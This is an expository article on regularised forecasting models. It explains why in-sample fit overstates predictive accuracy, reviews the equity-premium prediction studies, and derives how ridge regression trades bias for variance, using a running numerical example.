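# Regularised forecasting models: in-sample fit, out-of-sample accuracy and rolling-window evaluation

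## Forecasts, training windows and forecast errors

A regularised forecasting model is a statistical model that forecasters deliberately fit less closely to past data than they could, in the hope of predicting later data better. They usually do this by penalising large coefficients, which pulls the estimates towards zero, an effect called shrinkage. Economists use such models when they have many candidate predictors and few observations, as is normal with inflation, unemployment, exchange rates and stock returns. For example, in *Macroeconomic Forecasting and Machine Learning*, Chi, Fan and colleagues (2025) forecast the unemployment rate one month ahead from a large set of economic and financial series, and found shrinkage essential. Why a worse fit should give a better forecast depends on how forecasters fit and score the model.

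### Fitting and scoring a forecast

The target, y, is the quantity to be forecast. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir, 2022) defines the forecast origin as the last known data point, from which forecasting begins, and the horizon, h, as the length of time ahead that the forecast covers. A forecast of June's inflation made at the end of March has its origin in March and a horizon of three months. Predictors, x, are variables whose values the forecaster knows at the origin, such as an interest rate or last month's inflation.

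A linear predictive regression ties next period's target to today's predictors:

yₜ₊₁ = a + β₁x₁ₜ + β₂x₂ₜ + … + βₚxₚₜ + εₜ₊₁

Here p is the number of predictors, a is the intercept, the βs are the true coefficients, and ε is noise, the part of next period's value that today's predictors cannot account for. *Forecast-Agnostic Portfolios* (Guo and Wachter, 2026) uses the one-predictor version to forecast the stock market's return in excess of Treasury bills. The predictors must be dated before the target. A regression of this month's return on this month's interest rate may describe how the two move together, but nobody could have used it to forecast the return.

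Since the forecaster does not know the βs, they have to come from a training window, a stretch of past observations. Ordinary least squares (OLS) picks the coefficients b₀, b₁, …, bₚ that make the sum of squared gaps between actual and fitted values over that window as small as possible. The forecast then puts the newest predictor values into the fitted equation:

ŷₜ₊₁ = b₀ + b₁x₁ₜ + … + bₚxₚₜ

For a one-step forecast made at time t, the last complete training pair matches the predictors from t − 1 with the target at t. The predictors at t have no outcome yet and serve only to make the forecast. Longer horizons leave more of the recent predictor rows without outcomes. *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (Djogbenou, 2026) regresses the target directly on predictors from h periods earlier, so the newest predictor values available for training are h periods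 old.

Once the outcome arrives, the forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. Averaging the squared errors over P forecasts gives the mean squared prediction error:

MSPE = (1/P) × Σ (yₜ₊₁ − ŷₜ₊₁)²

Squaring gives large errors extra weight, which can matter a lot with financial data. *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers* (2024) reports an MSPE of 0.00341 for OLS forecasts of the monthly excess return on the S&P 500, the index of large US companies, from January 2000 to December 2023. The square root is about 0.058, so a typical error was close to 6 percentage points. For February to April 2020, the first months of the Covid-19 pandemic, the MSPE was 0.0799. Multiplying each MSPE by its number of months shows that those three months account for about a quarter of the total squared error over all 288.

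The familiar R² compares squared errors with the variation of the target around its own average:

R² = 1 − Σ (y − fitted value)² / Σ (y − average of y)²

In-sample R² is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared residuals to the sum of squared deviations from the average, both taken over the training data. OLS minimises the sum of squared residuals, so no other coefficients for the same predictors, including regularised ones, can give a higher in-sample R². Out-of-sample R² makes a similar comparison on later data, with a stated benchmark forecast in place of the average.

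Unlike a fitted value, a forecast uses coefficients estimated without the outcome it predicts. The lecture slides *Evaluating forecast accuracy* point out that fitted values are often not true forecasts, because their parameters are estimated from all the data. For example, if an analyst fits a mean to ten years of monthly returns, the "prediction" for the second month includes the return of that month and of the 118 after it. Measuring forecast accuracy properly requires a test set of data not used in the fitting, and in forecasting the test set should come later than the training set.

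### Why a time series is harder than a shuffled sample

The order of the rows carries no information when the task is to classify photographs, so an analyst can shuffle them, hold out a random fifth for testing, and repeat this with each of the other fifths. If the rows are months, the same procedure may train the model on 2009 to "forecast" 2008. Neighbouring rows also share data when past values of the target serve as predictors, because one month's figure is the outcome in one row and a predictor in the next several. Hewamalage and colleagues show this in their training table for such a model.

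Splitting the data by date does not fully reproduce a real forecaster's position, because statistical agencies revise their figures. Someone forecasting in 2010 did not have today's version of the 2010 figures. FRED-QD, a quarterly database of US economic series, is released in a new vintage every month, and *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* (2026) notes that estimates from a different vintage would differ.

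Many predictors are persistent, meaning that they move slowly, while the target fluctuates from month to month. *Robust Estimation of Regression Models with Potentially Endogenous Outliers* also lists first-order autocorrelations, the correlation of each series with its own value a month before. The figure is 0.04 for the S&P 500's excess return, 0.99 for the dividend-price ratio and the Treasury bill rate, and 0.96 for the spread between long-term and short-term interest rates. *Persistence-Robust Break Detection in Predictive CoVaR Regressions* (2024) reports similar values, from 0.959 to 0.994, for most of its stock-market predictors. At 0.994, half of any departure from the average remains after almost ten years. A ten-year window therefore has 120 rows but may contain only one real swing of the predictor, up or down, which gives little evidence of how the predictor affects returns.

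Persistence causes further problems when surprises in the predictor and the target are correlated. For example, a jump in share prices raises this month's return and lowers the dividend-price ratio at the same time. In short samples, this makes the OLS coefficient wrong on average. Economists call the effect Stambaugh bias, and *Nickell Meets Stambaugh* (2024) describes it as particularly severe for persistent predictors. Pitarakis (2025) explains in *Serial-Dependence and Persistence Robust Inference in Predictive Regressions* that the same combination often makes classical significance tests oversized, meaning that they falsely indicate predictability more often than their stated error rate allows.

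Samples are also short, and forecasters can extend them forward only by waiting for new data. The larger FRED-QD panel in *Bayesian precision factor models for high-dimensional macroeconomic time series* has 100 series and runs from the first quarter of 1996 to the last of 2025, which gives only 120 observations of each series. As the number of series approaches the number of observations, the sample covariance matrix becomes poorly conditioned, so small changes in the data produce large changes in its inverse, which OLS relies on. Monthly data help somewhat. The related monthly database, FRED-MD, has 128 series over about 750 months in the version that *Enhanced Random Subspace Local Projections for High-Dimensional Time Series Analysis* (2026) uses. However, forecasters often train on much less. *Tail-robust estimation of factor-adjusted vector autoregressive models for high-dimensional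 time series* (2025) forecasts 108 FRED-MD series from windows of 120 months.

Forecasters discard good data because relations change. Hewamalage and colleagues list ways in which a series can be non-stationary, including trends, shifting variance and structural breaks, which are sudden changes often accompanied by a new level. In Djogbenou's model, the coefficients drift smoothly over time, so the oldest observations describe a relation that no longer holds. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (Pollok, 2022) describes the dilemma for volatility estimates, which are noisy if the sample is short and out of date if it is long.

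It is harder to show that a particular relation has changed. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, re-examined 29 published predictors of the stock market's excess return, together with 17 older ones, on data running to the end of 2021. More than a third of the 29 had lost their statistical significance even in-sample. Guo and Wachter count only 5 of the 46 with a t-statistic above 2 on the extended samples, when chance alone might produce two or three. The relations may have been real and then faded, perhaps because investors traded on them once they were public, or their original significance may have been due to luck. The loss of significance alone cannot show which explanation is correct.

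### Forecasts that need no predictors

Several forecasts use only the target's own past, or nothing at all. They are the standard against which a regression has to justify itself.

| Forecast | Value forecast for yₜ₊ₕ | Best possible when the series is |
|---|---|---|
| Last value | yₜ | a random walk whose steps average zero |
| Last value plus drift | yₜ + h × d, where d = (yₜ − y₁)/(t − 1) | a random walk whose steps have some other average |
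| Historical mean | average of y₁, …, yₜ | independent noise around a constant level |
| Zero | 0 | independent noise around zero |

A random walk is a series that moves each period by an independent random step. If the steps average zero, Hewamalage and colleagues note, the last value is in theory the best forecast there is, and any more elaborate method that beats it has done so by chance. The textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* makes the matching point for the historical mean, which is optimal for a series that deviates at random around a long-term level. (For the two forecasts with an estimated quantity, the drift and the mean, "best" supposes enough history to pin that quantity down.)

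In finance some of these forecasts coincide, and papers that seem to use different benchmarks may be using the same one. Let p be the logarithm of a price and let the return be its change, rₜ = pₜ − pₜ₋₁. Nau (2014), in *Notes on the random walk model*, shows that the drift estimate is the average of all past changes, because the intermediate prices cancel when one adds the changes up:

d = (pₜ − p₁)/(t − 1) = average of r₂, …, rₜ

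The random walk with drift forecasts next period's log price as pₜ + d, where pₜ is the current log price and d is the historical mean return. Subtracting pₜ gives an implied return forecast of d. A random walk without drift forecasts pₜ, which implies a return of zero. The price and return forecasts have the same error, since pₜ₊₁ − (pₜ + d) equals rₜ₊₁ − d. Using the last observed return as the forecast would be a mistake, because if returns are independent, the forecast error would have twice the variance of the return itself.

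Forecasting the log of an index or its monthly change gives the same errors, but the R² differs because it also depends on how much the forecast quantity varies. In Nau's data, the log of the S&P 500 rose by about 4 between 1950 and 2009, while its monthly changes had a standard deviation of 0.042. A forecast of no change therefore has an R² above 0.99 for the log index, although it explains none of the variation in monthly returns.

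Whether to include drift depends on how well one can estimate it. Nau finds an average monthly change of 0.57% for the S&P 500 over that period, with a standard deviation of 4.2%. An average estimated from a ten-year window would therefore have a standard error of about 0.38 percentage points, two-thirds of the average itself. For the daily dollar-euro exchange rate from 1999 to 2009, the estimated drift is smaller than its standard error even with 2,669 observations. Moosa and Burns (2016), in *The random walk as a forecasting benchmark*, conclude that there is no theoretical reason why the random walk without drift should always forecast exchange rates better, and that the question is empirical.

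These simple forecasts are special cases of the predictive regression. If every slope is set to zero, only the intercept remains, and its OLS estimate is the historical mean. If the intercept is also dropped, the forecast is zero, which is the convention that *Out of Sample Predictability in Predictive Regressions with Many Predictor Candidates* (2023) adopts in a model without an intercept. So a forecaster who prefers the historical mean to a regression in effect estimates every slope as zero.

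### Twenty weak predictors and 120 months

A small artificial example shows why that choice matters. It has T = 120 months of data and p = 20 predictors. The predictors are uncorrelated, each with mean zero and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The forecaster knows that the target has mean zero, so does not estimate an intercept. The squares of the 20 true coefficients sum to 0.02. If the coefficients were all the same size, each would be about 0.032 in absolute value.

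The variance of the target is then 0.02 + 1 = 1.02. A forecast using the true coefficients would explain 0.02/1.02 of it, or about 2%, and have an expected squared error of 1.00. A forecast of zero every month has an expected squared error of 1.02, so using the predictors can reduce that error by at most 0.02.

The example's population R² of 2% is generous for monthly stock returns. Population R² is the share of the variation in returns that predictors would explain if their coefficients were known. Guo and Wachter infer from published predictors that it is about 0.14% for a single predictor. *Evaluating LLM Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (2026), which tests AI research agents on simulated returns, sets the corresponding figure between 0 and 1%. However, the example divides its 2% among 20 predictors, so each has about 0.1%, which is close to Guo and Wachter's estimate.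 The example makes forecasting easier in other respects. The months are independent of each other, the coefficients never change and the predictors do not persist, so any problems come from sampling noise alone.

The forecast error splits into two parts, in the manner of Djogbenou's decomposition (which has a further term for predictors that are themselves estimates):

yₜ₊₁ − ŷₜ₊₁ = εₜ₊₁ − [(b₁ − β₁)x₁ₜ + … + (b₂₀ − β₂₀)x₂₀,ₜ]

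Nobody can do anything about the first part. The second comes from errors in the coefficients, and because the predictors are uncorrelated with variance 1, its expected square for a new month is simply the sum of the squared coefficient errors:

expected squared forecast error = 1 + (b₁ − β₁)² + … + (b₂₀ − β₂₀)²

The OLS estimates are the 20 coefficients that fit the 120 months most closely. Setting all 20 to zero instead gives a sum of squared coefficient errors of exactly 0.02. Shrinking the OLS coefficients part of the way to zero gives a continuous range of estimates between these two. The forecaster cannot compute the sum of squared coefficient errors for any of these estimates, because it depends on the unknown βs, and the in-sample R² is highest for OLS whatever the βs are. The forecaster therefore needs another way to tell from the data which estimate forecasts best.

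## Why in-sample R² overstates predictive value

The OLS coefficients depend on the training outcomes, which include noise, so part of the in-sample fit is a fit to noise that will be different in later months. Fitting this noise raises the in-sample R² and makes the forecasts less accurate. For OLS, one can calculate both effects from the number of predictors p, the number of observations T and the noise variance σ².

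### Training error and test error

The calculation is simplest with a fixed design, in which the test data are new outcomes at the same predictor values. We also assume that the noise is independent from month to month with constant variance, and omit the intercept.

The noise in T outcomes has an expected sum of squares of Tσ². With p coefficients, the fitted values can vary in p independent directions out of T, and OLS absorbs all the noise that lies in those directions, on average pσ². The residuals keep the remaining (T − p)σ². Per observation:

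expected training error = σ²(1 − p/T)

On the fresh outcomes, the error contains new noise with variance σ², plus the old noise that the fitted values absorbed, which comes to pσ²/T per observation. The old and new noise are independent, so their variances add:

expected test error = σ²(1 + p/T)

In a least-squares regression with p coefficients, T observations and noise variance σ², the expected squared error is 2pσ²/T higher out of sample than in sample. Half of this gap arises because fitting the coefficients to the training data lowers the in-sample error below σ². The other half arises because errors in the estimated coefficients raise the forecast error above σ².

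The statistician Bradley Efron gave the gap a more general form, which holds for squared error under almost any fitting method:

expected test error − expected training error = (2/T) × Σ cov(yₜ, fitted valueₜ)

At the same predictor values, an outcome used to fit the model and a new outcome have the same mean and variance, so their expected squared errors differ only through the product of outcome and fitted value. The new outcome is independent of the fitted value, but the old one helped to determine it, so the difference is twice the covariance between the old outcome and its fitted value. For OLS, these covariances sum to pσ² over the T observations, so the average difference is again 2pσ²/T. The sum is smaller for a method that follows the data less closely, and dividing it by σ² gives the method's effective degrees of freedom.

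The same covariance inflates trading results. Jacquier, Muhle-Karbe and Mulligan (2025), in *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models*, study an investor who regresses returns on several signals and trades in proportion to the forecasts. Part of the profit is the error in the coefficients multiplied by the noise in returns. That part averages zero on new data but more than zero on the training data, because the same noise produced the coefficient errors. In their simulation of commodity futures, a strategy fitted to ten years of data kept about 30% of its in-sample Sharpe ratio (average profit divided by the standard deviation of profit), compared with a common rule of thumb of 50%. They attribute the loss to the large number of parameters and note that regularisation would reduce it.

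### Twenty weak predictors under OLS

In the running example, T is 120, p is 20 and σ² is 1. Each OLS coefficient has an error variance of 1/120, so the 20 squared coefficient errors sum to p/T, or about 0.167, on average.

| Forecast | Expected squared error | R² against the zero forecast |
|---|---|---|
| OLS, on the training data | 0.833 | 18.3% |
| OLS, on new data | 1.167 | −14.4% |
| Zero | 1.020 | 0% |
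| True coefficients | 1.000 | 2.0% |

Although the predictors contain real information, a forecaster using OLS would do better to ignore them. Knowing the true coefficients would reduce the expected squared error by 0.02, but estimating them adds 0.167.

These figures are approximate because each R² is one minus a ratio of expected values, which differs slightly from the expected R². The fixed design also understates forecast error, because real forecasts use new predictor values. If the predictors are normally distributed, the squared coefficient errors sum to p/(T − p − 1) on average, or 0.202, and the out-of-sample R² falls to −17.8%. Estimating an intercept hardly changes the comparison if the benchmark is then the historical mean, which also has to be estimated.

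An in-sample R² of 18.3% looks impressive until one works out what useless predictors would achieve. Once the regression includes an intercept, the target varies around its average in T − 1 independent directions. Predictors unrelated to the target pick out p of these, and by symmetry they capture an average share of

expected R² with no predictability = p/(T − 1)

With 20 predictors and 120 observations, as in this example, the expected in-sample R² is 20/119, or 16.8%, even if the predictors have no predictive value. If the noise is normal, the standard deviation of this R² across samples is nearly 5 percentage points. The real predictability in the example raises the expected R² by less than 2 points, which is too little to detect from a single sample's R².

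An OLS regression on a predictor always fits at least as well in-sample as the historical mean, because the historical mean is the same regression with a slope of zero. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* (2026) reports that all of its stock-return predictors beat the historical mean in-sample, using training windows of 54 and 42 months, but this is not evidence that they can forecast returns. Even a single useless predictor would have an average in-sample R² of 1.9% over 54 months. The paper gives more weight to its out-of-sample results.

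Guo and Wachter show that, with one predictor, the expected out-of-sample R² is roughly the population R² minus 1/t, where t is the number of training observations. With 500 months of training data, a predictor needs a population R² of 0.2% for its expected out-of-sample R² to reach zero, which is more than the 0.14% they infer for published predictors. A typical published predictor could therefore have a negative out-of-sample R² even if its relation with returns were real and never changed.

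In-sample R² overstates predictive value much more when a model has more predictors. Welch and Goyal (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, put almost all of their predictors of the annual US equity premium, the stock market's excess return, into one "kitchen sink" regression. Its adjusted in-sample R² was 13.8% on data from 1927 to 2005, but its out-of-sample R² was −139%. The first forecasts used only about 20 annual observations to estimate the coefficients of more than a dozen predictors. With 13 unrelated, normally distributed predictors and 20 observations, p/(T − p − 1) is above 2, so coefficient errors alone would more than triple the squared error.

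### What adjusted R², Mallows' Cp and AIC correct

Since the average size of the illusion is known, one can subtract it. Adjusted R² replaces the two sums of squares in R² with unbiased estimates of the corresponding variances:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²) × (T − 1)/(T − p − 1)

In the example, which has no intercept, the last factor becomes 120/100, and the adjusted R² is about 2%. This matches the population R², which a forecaster could achieve only by knowing the true coefficients. The estimated coefficients give an out-of-sample R² of −14.4%. Adjusted R² corrects the upward bias in the training score but does not account for the forecast accuracy lost to estimation error.

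Mallows' Cp, named after the statistician Colin Mallows, covers both. Written in units of squared error, it adds the whole gap to the training error:

Cp = training error + 2pσ̂²/T

where σ̂² is an estimate of the noise variance, usually from the largest model under consideration. In the example it averages 0.833 + 0.333, or 1.167, which is exactly the fixed-design test error. The zero forecast has no coefficients and scores 1.02, so Cp on average favours it, correctly.

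The Akaike information criterion (AIC) applies similar reasoning to the likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the data. For a regression with normal noise, the AIC equals T × ln(training error) + 2p, up to a constant, and lower values are better. At the average training errors, the AIC is 18.1 for OLS and 2.4 for the zero forecast.

All three corrections count the model's coefficients and assume that the analyst chose the model before looking at the data, that the noise is independent, and that the future will follow the same relation as the past. Each of these assumptions often fails in forecasting, and the in-sample fit then overstates predictive accuracy by more than 2pσ²/T.

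### Reporting the best of many predictors

Suppose an analyst tries 20 useless, unrelated predictors one at a time on 120 months of data and reports only the best. A predictor chosen in advance would have an average R² of 0.8%. The best of the 20 has an R² above 3.7% about half the time, and the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 64%. Using adjusted R² lowers 3.7% only to 2.9%, because it corrects for the one coefficient in the reported regression but not for the 19 discarded regressions.

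If 20 researchers each test one variable and journals publish only the significant result, readers see the same result as if one researcher had tested all 20 and reported the best. Guo and Wachter remark that every predictor in the literature must have been significant in some specification at some time, or nobody would have published it. Formal corrections for such searches exist, but they require some idea of how many models people tried.

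Models chosen for their past forecasting success can also predict poorly. Each year, Welch and Goyal used whichever combination of their predictors had the smallest accumulated forecast errors up to that date, out of all possible combinations, and this procedure had an out-of-sample R² of −22.5%. The errors came from genuine forecasts, but with so many combinations to choose from, much of the best one's record was still due to luck.

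### Trending and persistent series

In 1974 the econometricians Clive Granger and Paul Newbold simulated pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 observations long, and regressed one on the other. The usual t-test showed a significant relation about three-quarters of the time. They called such results spurious regressions. Each random walk drifts away from its starting point for long stretches, so any two will usually seem to move together or in opposite directions. The t-test wrongly counts every observation as independent evidence of a relation.

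Series that eventually return to their average can cause the same trouble. Take two unrelated series that each have a monthly autocorrelation of 0.96. By a standard approximation, the correlation between them over T months is as variable as one from

T × (1 − 0.96²)/(1 + 0.96²)

independent observations. For 120 months that is about five. The same problem arises when a forecaster regresses the level of an exchange rate or a commodity price on another slow-moving series.

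This problem barely affects one-month stock returns, because their autocorrelation is close to zero, but it does affect returns over longer horizons. If an analyst records the 12-month return every month, neighbouring observations share 11 months, and a 54-month window contains fewer than five non-overlapping returns. *When and Why Naïve Diversification Works* finds that in-sample R² rises with the forecast horizon. A real but slow-moving relation could produce that pattern, but so could a persistent predictor unrelated to returns.

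Stambaugh bias affects even one-month returns. The usual model has one equation for the return and one for the predictor:

rₜ₊₁ = a + βxₜ + uₜ₊₁

xₜ₊₁ = c + ρxₜ + vₜ₊₁

In a short sample OLS tends to underestimate ρ, because the predictor's sample average lies in the middle of whatever path the predictor took. The predictor then seems to return to its average faster than it really does. If its surprises v are correlated with the return surprises u, the error carries over to the slope b:

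average of b − β ≈ −[cov(u, v)/var(v)] × (1 + 3ρ)/T

For the log dividend-price ratio, the two surprises are roughly equal and opposite, so cov(u, v)/var(v) is close to −1. With ρ at 0.99 and 120 months of data, the bias is about +0.033. Even if the true slope were zero, a dividend-price ratio 10% above normal would seem to forecast an extra return of a third of a percentage point a month. With 500 months of data, the bias falls to 0.008.

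Welch and Goyal allow for this in their significance tests. They simulate 10,000 histories in which returns are unpredictable but the predictor has its actual persistence and its actual correlation with return surprises, and count how often these histories match the observed result. This makes the significance test fairer but does not change the OLS estimates of the slope and R².

### Relations that belong to one period

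A full-sample regression can also fit well because the relation was strong for a few decades, or a few years, and absent afterwards. Welch and Goyal looked for this by taking the coefficients fitted to the whole sample and measuring their fit over the last 30 years alone, 1976 to 2005. Four single predictors of the annual equity premium had been significant in-sample:

| Predictor | Adjusted in-sample R², whole sample | In-sample R², last 30 years | Out-of-sample R² |
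|---|---|---|---|
| Book-to-market ratio | 3.2% | −12.4% | −1.7% |
| Investment-to-capital ratio | 6.6% | −8.1% | −1.8% |
| Net share issuance | 8.2% | −5.1% | −5.1% |
| Shares as a fraction of all new securities | 9.2% | −10.4% | 2.0% |

Regressions on all four predictors fitted the last 30 years worse than a simple average did, even though the data used to estimate them included those years. The book-to-market ratio had worked very well until the oil shock of 1973–75. About half of the investment-to-capital ratio's apparent success came from that shock.

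Estimation noise alone would also give poor out-of-sample results, as Guo and Wachter's rule shows, so a negative out-of-sample R² does not prove that a relation changed. The timing of the errors is more informative. If the relation is stable, forecasts should improve as the training sample grows, but Welch and Goyal found good forecasts early and bad ones late.

Later evidence helps to distinguish predictive relations that faded from those that never existed. Guo and Wachter turned each predictor into a simple trading rule and measured its alpha, the return not explained by exposure to the market. The alphas were no longer significant after publication, but in the years before the original samples began they were about as large as in the samples themselves. If the original results had been pure luck, the alphas should have disappeared in the earlier data too. The pattern suggests that investors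 learned of the relations and traded on them until they disappeared. If so, an in-sample R² from before publication overstates how well a predictor will forecast returns afterwards.

### The equity-premium studies

Goyal and Welch (2004), in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, concluded that none of the variables they examined would have helped a real investor forecast better than the historical mean. The 2007 version was slightly less negative: twelve single predictors were insignificant even in-sample, and of the four in the table, only the last also forecast significantly better than the mean out of sample.

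Another variable, which compares consumption with wealth and income, reached an out-of-sample R² of 16.8%. But researchers usually estimate its weights from the whole sample, including years after the forecast. When Welch and Goyal rebuilt it using only data available at each date, the R² fell to −4.3%.

Of the 29 newer variables in the 2024 study by Goyal and colleagues, more than a third had lost their in-sample significance, and half of the rest performed poorly out of sample. At most nine or ten therefore passed both tests, and Goyal and colleagues describe only a small number as still performing reasonably well.

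Failure to reproduce the original work does not explain this. The three economists reproduced the original findings of all but two papers, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *46 Possible Stock Market Strategies from Academics Get a Retest*, which describes a version with data to 2020. Most of the extended data came from the samples used in the original papers, so a predictor had to do badly in the few added years to lose significance.

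The article names five survivors from the 46. The table below gives their results and, for comparison, those of three of the failures. The results come from Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's summary in *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, which also ends in 2020.

| Predictor | Return period | t-statistic | In-sample R² | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
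| *Survivors* | | | | |
| Accounting accruals of all firms | Year | 2.98 | 12.8% | 16.7% |
| Fourth-quarter consumption growth | Year | −1.77 | 6.4% | 6.9% |
| Bank credit standards | Quarter | −1.65 | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Investment-to-capital ratio | Quarter | −3.42 | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Treasury bill rate | Month | −1.71 | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| *Failures* | | | | |
| Cyclical consumption | Quarter | −3.57 | 4.3% | −1.2% |
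| Factor from many book-to-market ratios | Month | 3.44 | 3.8% | −2.2% |
| Investor sentiment | Month | 2.66 | 1.0% | −1.2% |

The summary has a second set of estimates for the two annual predictors, with out-of-sample R² of 12.5% and 4.9%. In-sample strength is a poor guide to which variables lasted. All three variables that failed have larger t-statistics in absolute value than three of the five that lasted.

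A predictor that passes an out-of-sample test may still be unreliable. Most of the success of accruals came from the market's fall in 2000–2002, as UCLA Anderson Review notes, and none of the five predictors significantly outperformed simply holding shares. The two best-known reversals are also discouraging. The share-issuance fraction, the only one of the four to succeed in the first study, has a negative out-of-sample R² in both sets of annual estimates in the second. The investment-to-capital ratio went from failing with annual returns to succeeding with quarterly ones.

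John Campbell and Samuel Thompson replied to the first study in 2008 by showing that many of the same regressions do beat the historical mean once the forecaster imposes two weak restrictions. If the estimated slope has the opposite sign to what theory predicts, the forecaster sets it to zero. If the regression forecasts a negative equity premium, the forecaster replaces the forecast with zero, on the grounds that investors who dislike risk would not hold shares they expected to return less than Treasury bills. The gains in R² were small, but Campbell and Thompson argued that an investor could profit from them.

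The restrictions seem to help, though perhaps not because the economic theory is right. Across the 46 predictors, Guo and Wachter find that ruling out negative forecasts makes the out-of-sample R² less negative on average, but the median stays below zero. A corresponding upper limit on forecasts, which the theory does not justify, helps almost as much. They conclude that the benefit comes mainly from reducing the variance of the estimated coefficient.

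In the running example, suppose that all 20 true coefficients have the same absolute size, 0.032, and that the forecaster knows their signs. The standard error of each OLS estimate is 0.091, so with normal noise more than a third of the estimates have the wrong sign. Setting those to zero cuts the expected sum of squared coefficient errors from 0.167 to 0.092 and raises the out-of-sample R² from −14.4% to −7.0%. The forecasts are still worse than a forecast of zero, because the remaining estimates have an average absolute size of 0.086, nearly three times the true value.

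## How a penalty on coefficients exchanges bias for variance

Setting the wrong-signed coefficients to zero biases the estimates in the running example. Measured in the direction of the true sign, they average 0.054, while the OLS estimates average exactly the true size, 0.032. The forecasts still improve because the restricted estimates vary much less from sample to sample. Ridge regression also adds bias to reduce variance, and the forecaster can set its penalty to give any amount of shrinkage from none to complete.

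### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose the predictors have particular values x at the forecast origin. Let f(x) be the true expected outcome, β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, and let ŷ be the forecast. The expected squared forecast error has three parts:

E(y − ŷ)² = σ² + (E ŷ − f(x))² + variance of ŷ

The noise variance σ² comes from averaging over possible values of the new outcome, and the other two terms come from averaging over possible training samples. If the model is refitted on many samples of the same length from the same process, and used to forecast at the same x each time, bias is the gap between the average forecast and f(x), and variance measures how widely the forecasts scatter around their average. The cross-products vanish because the new noise is independent of the training data and deviations from an average have mean zero. Quinn (2026), in *From Linear Models to Machine Learning*, stresses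 that the expectation covers both the new observation and the estimation procedure. Getting a single figure for the model also requires averaging over the possible values of x.

A forecaster has only one history and so cannot measure a forecast's bias and variance separately, but we can calculate both in an artificial example. In the running example, OLS has no bias, so estimation adds 20/120, or 0.167, to its expected squared error, all of it variance, V. The zero forecast has no variance, so its excess error of 0.02 is all squared bias, B.

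### The ridge objective and its solution

Ridge regression picks the coefficients that minimise

(1/T) × Σ (yₜ₊₁ − b₁x₁ₜ − … − bₚxₚₜ)² + λ × (b₁² + … + bₚ²)

The first term is the training error, and the second charges for large coefficients at a rate set by the penalty strength λ. If X is the table of predictor values, with T rows and p columns, and y is the column of outcomes, the solution is

b(λ) = (X′X/T + λI)⁻¹ X′y/T

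where I is the identity matrix. With λ at zero this is the OLS formula. Adding λ to the diagonal of X′X/T makes the matrix safe to invert even when predictors nearly duplicate one another, which was the original purpose. Hoerl and Kennard (1970), in *Ridge Regression*, wanted usable coefficients from correlated industrial data, where OLS often gave values that made no physical sense.

The case of one predictor shows what the penalty does. Let d be the average of x² over the training window and c the average of x times y. The objective is then a constant, minus 2bc, plus b²d, plus λb². Setting its derivative with respect to b to zero gives b = c/(d + λ). The OLS estimate is c/d, so ridge keeps the share

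s = d/(d + λ)

of the OLS estimate. In the running example every predictor has d = 1 and the predictors are uncorrelated, so all 20 coefficients keep the same share, 1/(1 + λ). *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists* (2018) gives this formula for any set of uncorrelated predictors scaled in this way.

Many authors leave out the factor 1/T, so their penalty is T times as large for the same estimates. *A Simple Approximation to the Distribution of the Ridge Regression Estimator* (Montiel Olea, Strong and colleagues, 2026) quotes a formula for the best penalty that gives 1,000 in the running example, which is 8.3 on the scale used here. Forecasters usually leave the intercept out of the penalty. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* (Guo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this is equivalent to subtracting the training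 averages from the target and the predictors, running ridge without an intercept, and adding the averages back. The forecast therefore approaches the historical mean as the penalty grows without limit.

### Why weakly measured directions shrink most

Real predictors are correlated, and ridge then treats different combinations of them differently. For any p predictors one can find p weighted combinations that are uncorrelated with each other in the training window. Statisticians call them principal components, and each is a direction in which the predictors can move. If d is the variance of one such direction and α its true coefficient, ridge keeps the share d/(d + λ) of the OLS estimate in that direction, exactly as with a single predictor. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, derives the bias and variance that follow, which in the notation used here are

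bias = −α × λ/(d + λ)

variance = (σ²/T) × d/(d + λ)²

Both formulas treat the training predictors as fixed and the noise as independent with constant variance. Economic data often violate the noise assumption, so Montiel Olea and colleagues derive a large-sample approximation for noise that is correlated over time or has changing variance. The bias keeps the same form, while the variance formula replaces σ² with a matrix that describes the dependence. Their approximation assumes a fixed number of predictors and true coefficients close to the values ridge shrinks them towards.

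Take two interest rates, each with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.95. Their sum and their difference are uncorrelated. With both scaled by √2, T = 120, noise variance 1 and a penalty of 0.1, the formulas give:

| | Sum of the two rates | Difference between them |
|---|---|---|
| Variance, d | 1.95 | 0.05 |
| Standard error under OLS | 0.065 | 0.408 |
| Share of the OLS estimate kept | 95% | 33% |
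| Standard error under ridge | 0.062 | 0.136 |

The two rates rarely moved apart during the window, so the data contain little evidence on what happens when they do. Many different coefficients on their difference fit almost equally well, and which one fits best depends on noise. Jolakoski (2026), in *Ridge Regression from Poisson Resetting*, describes ridge as acting most strongly on the coefficients that the data do not determine reliably.

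However, a large standard error does not by itself explain why weak directions deserve more shrinkage in a forecast. The coefficient on the difference has a large error, but the difference also moves very little, so that error is multiplied by something small. If new months resemble the training months, every direction adds the same amount to the expected squared error of an OLS forecast, σ²/T. The directions differ in how much there is to gain. A direction contributes dα² to the predictable variation, which is small when d is small unless α is unusually large. Balancing the two gives the best share to keep:

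best share = dα²/(dα² + σ²/T) = d/(d + σ²/(Tα²))

This has the ridge form, with λ equal to σ²/(Tα²). A single penalty gives every direction its best share only if α² is the same in all of them. Otherwise each direction needs its own penalty, and Hoerl and Kennard derive the same expression for a general version of ridge that allows this.

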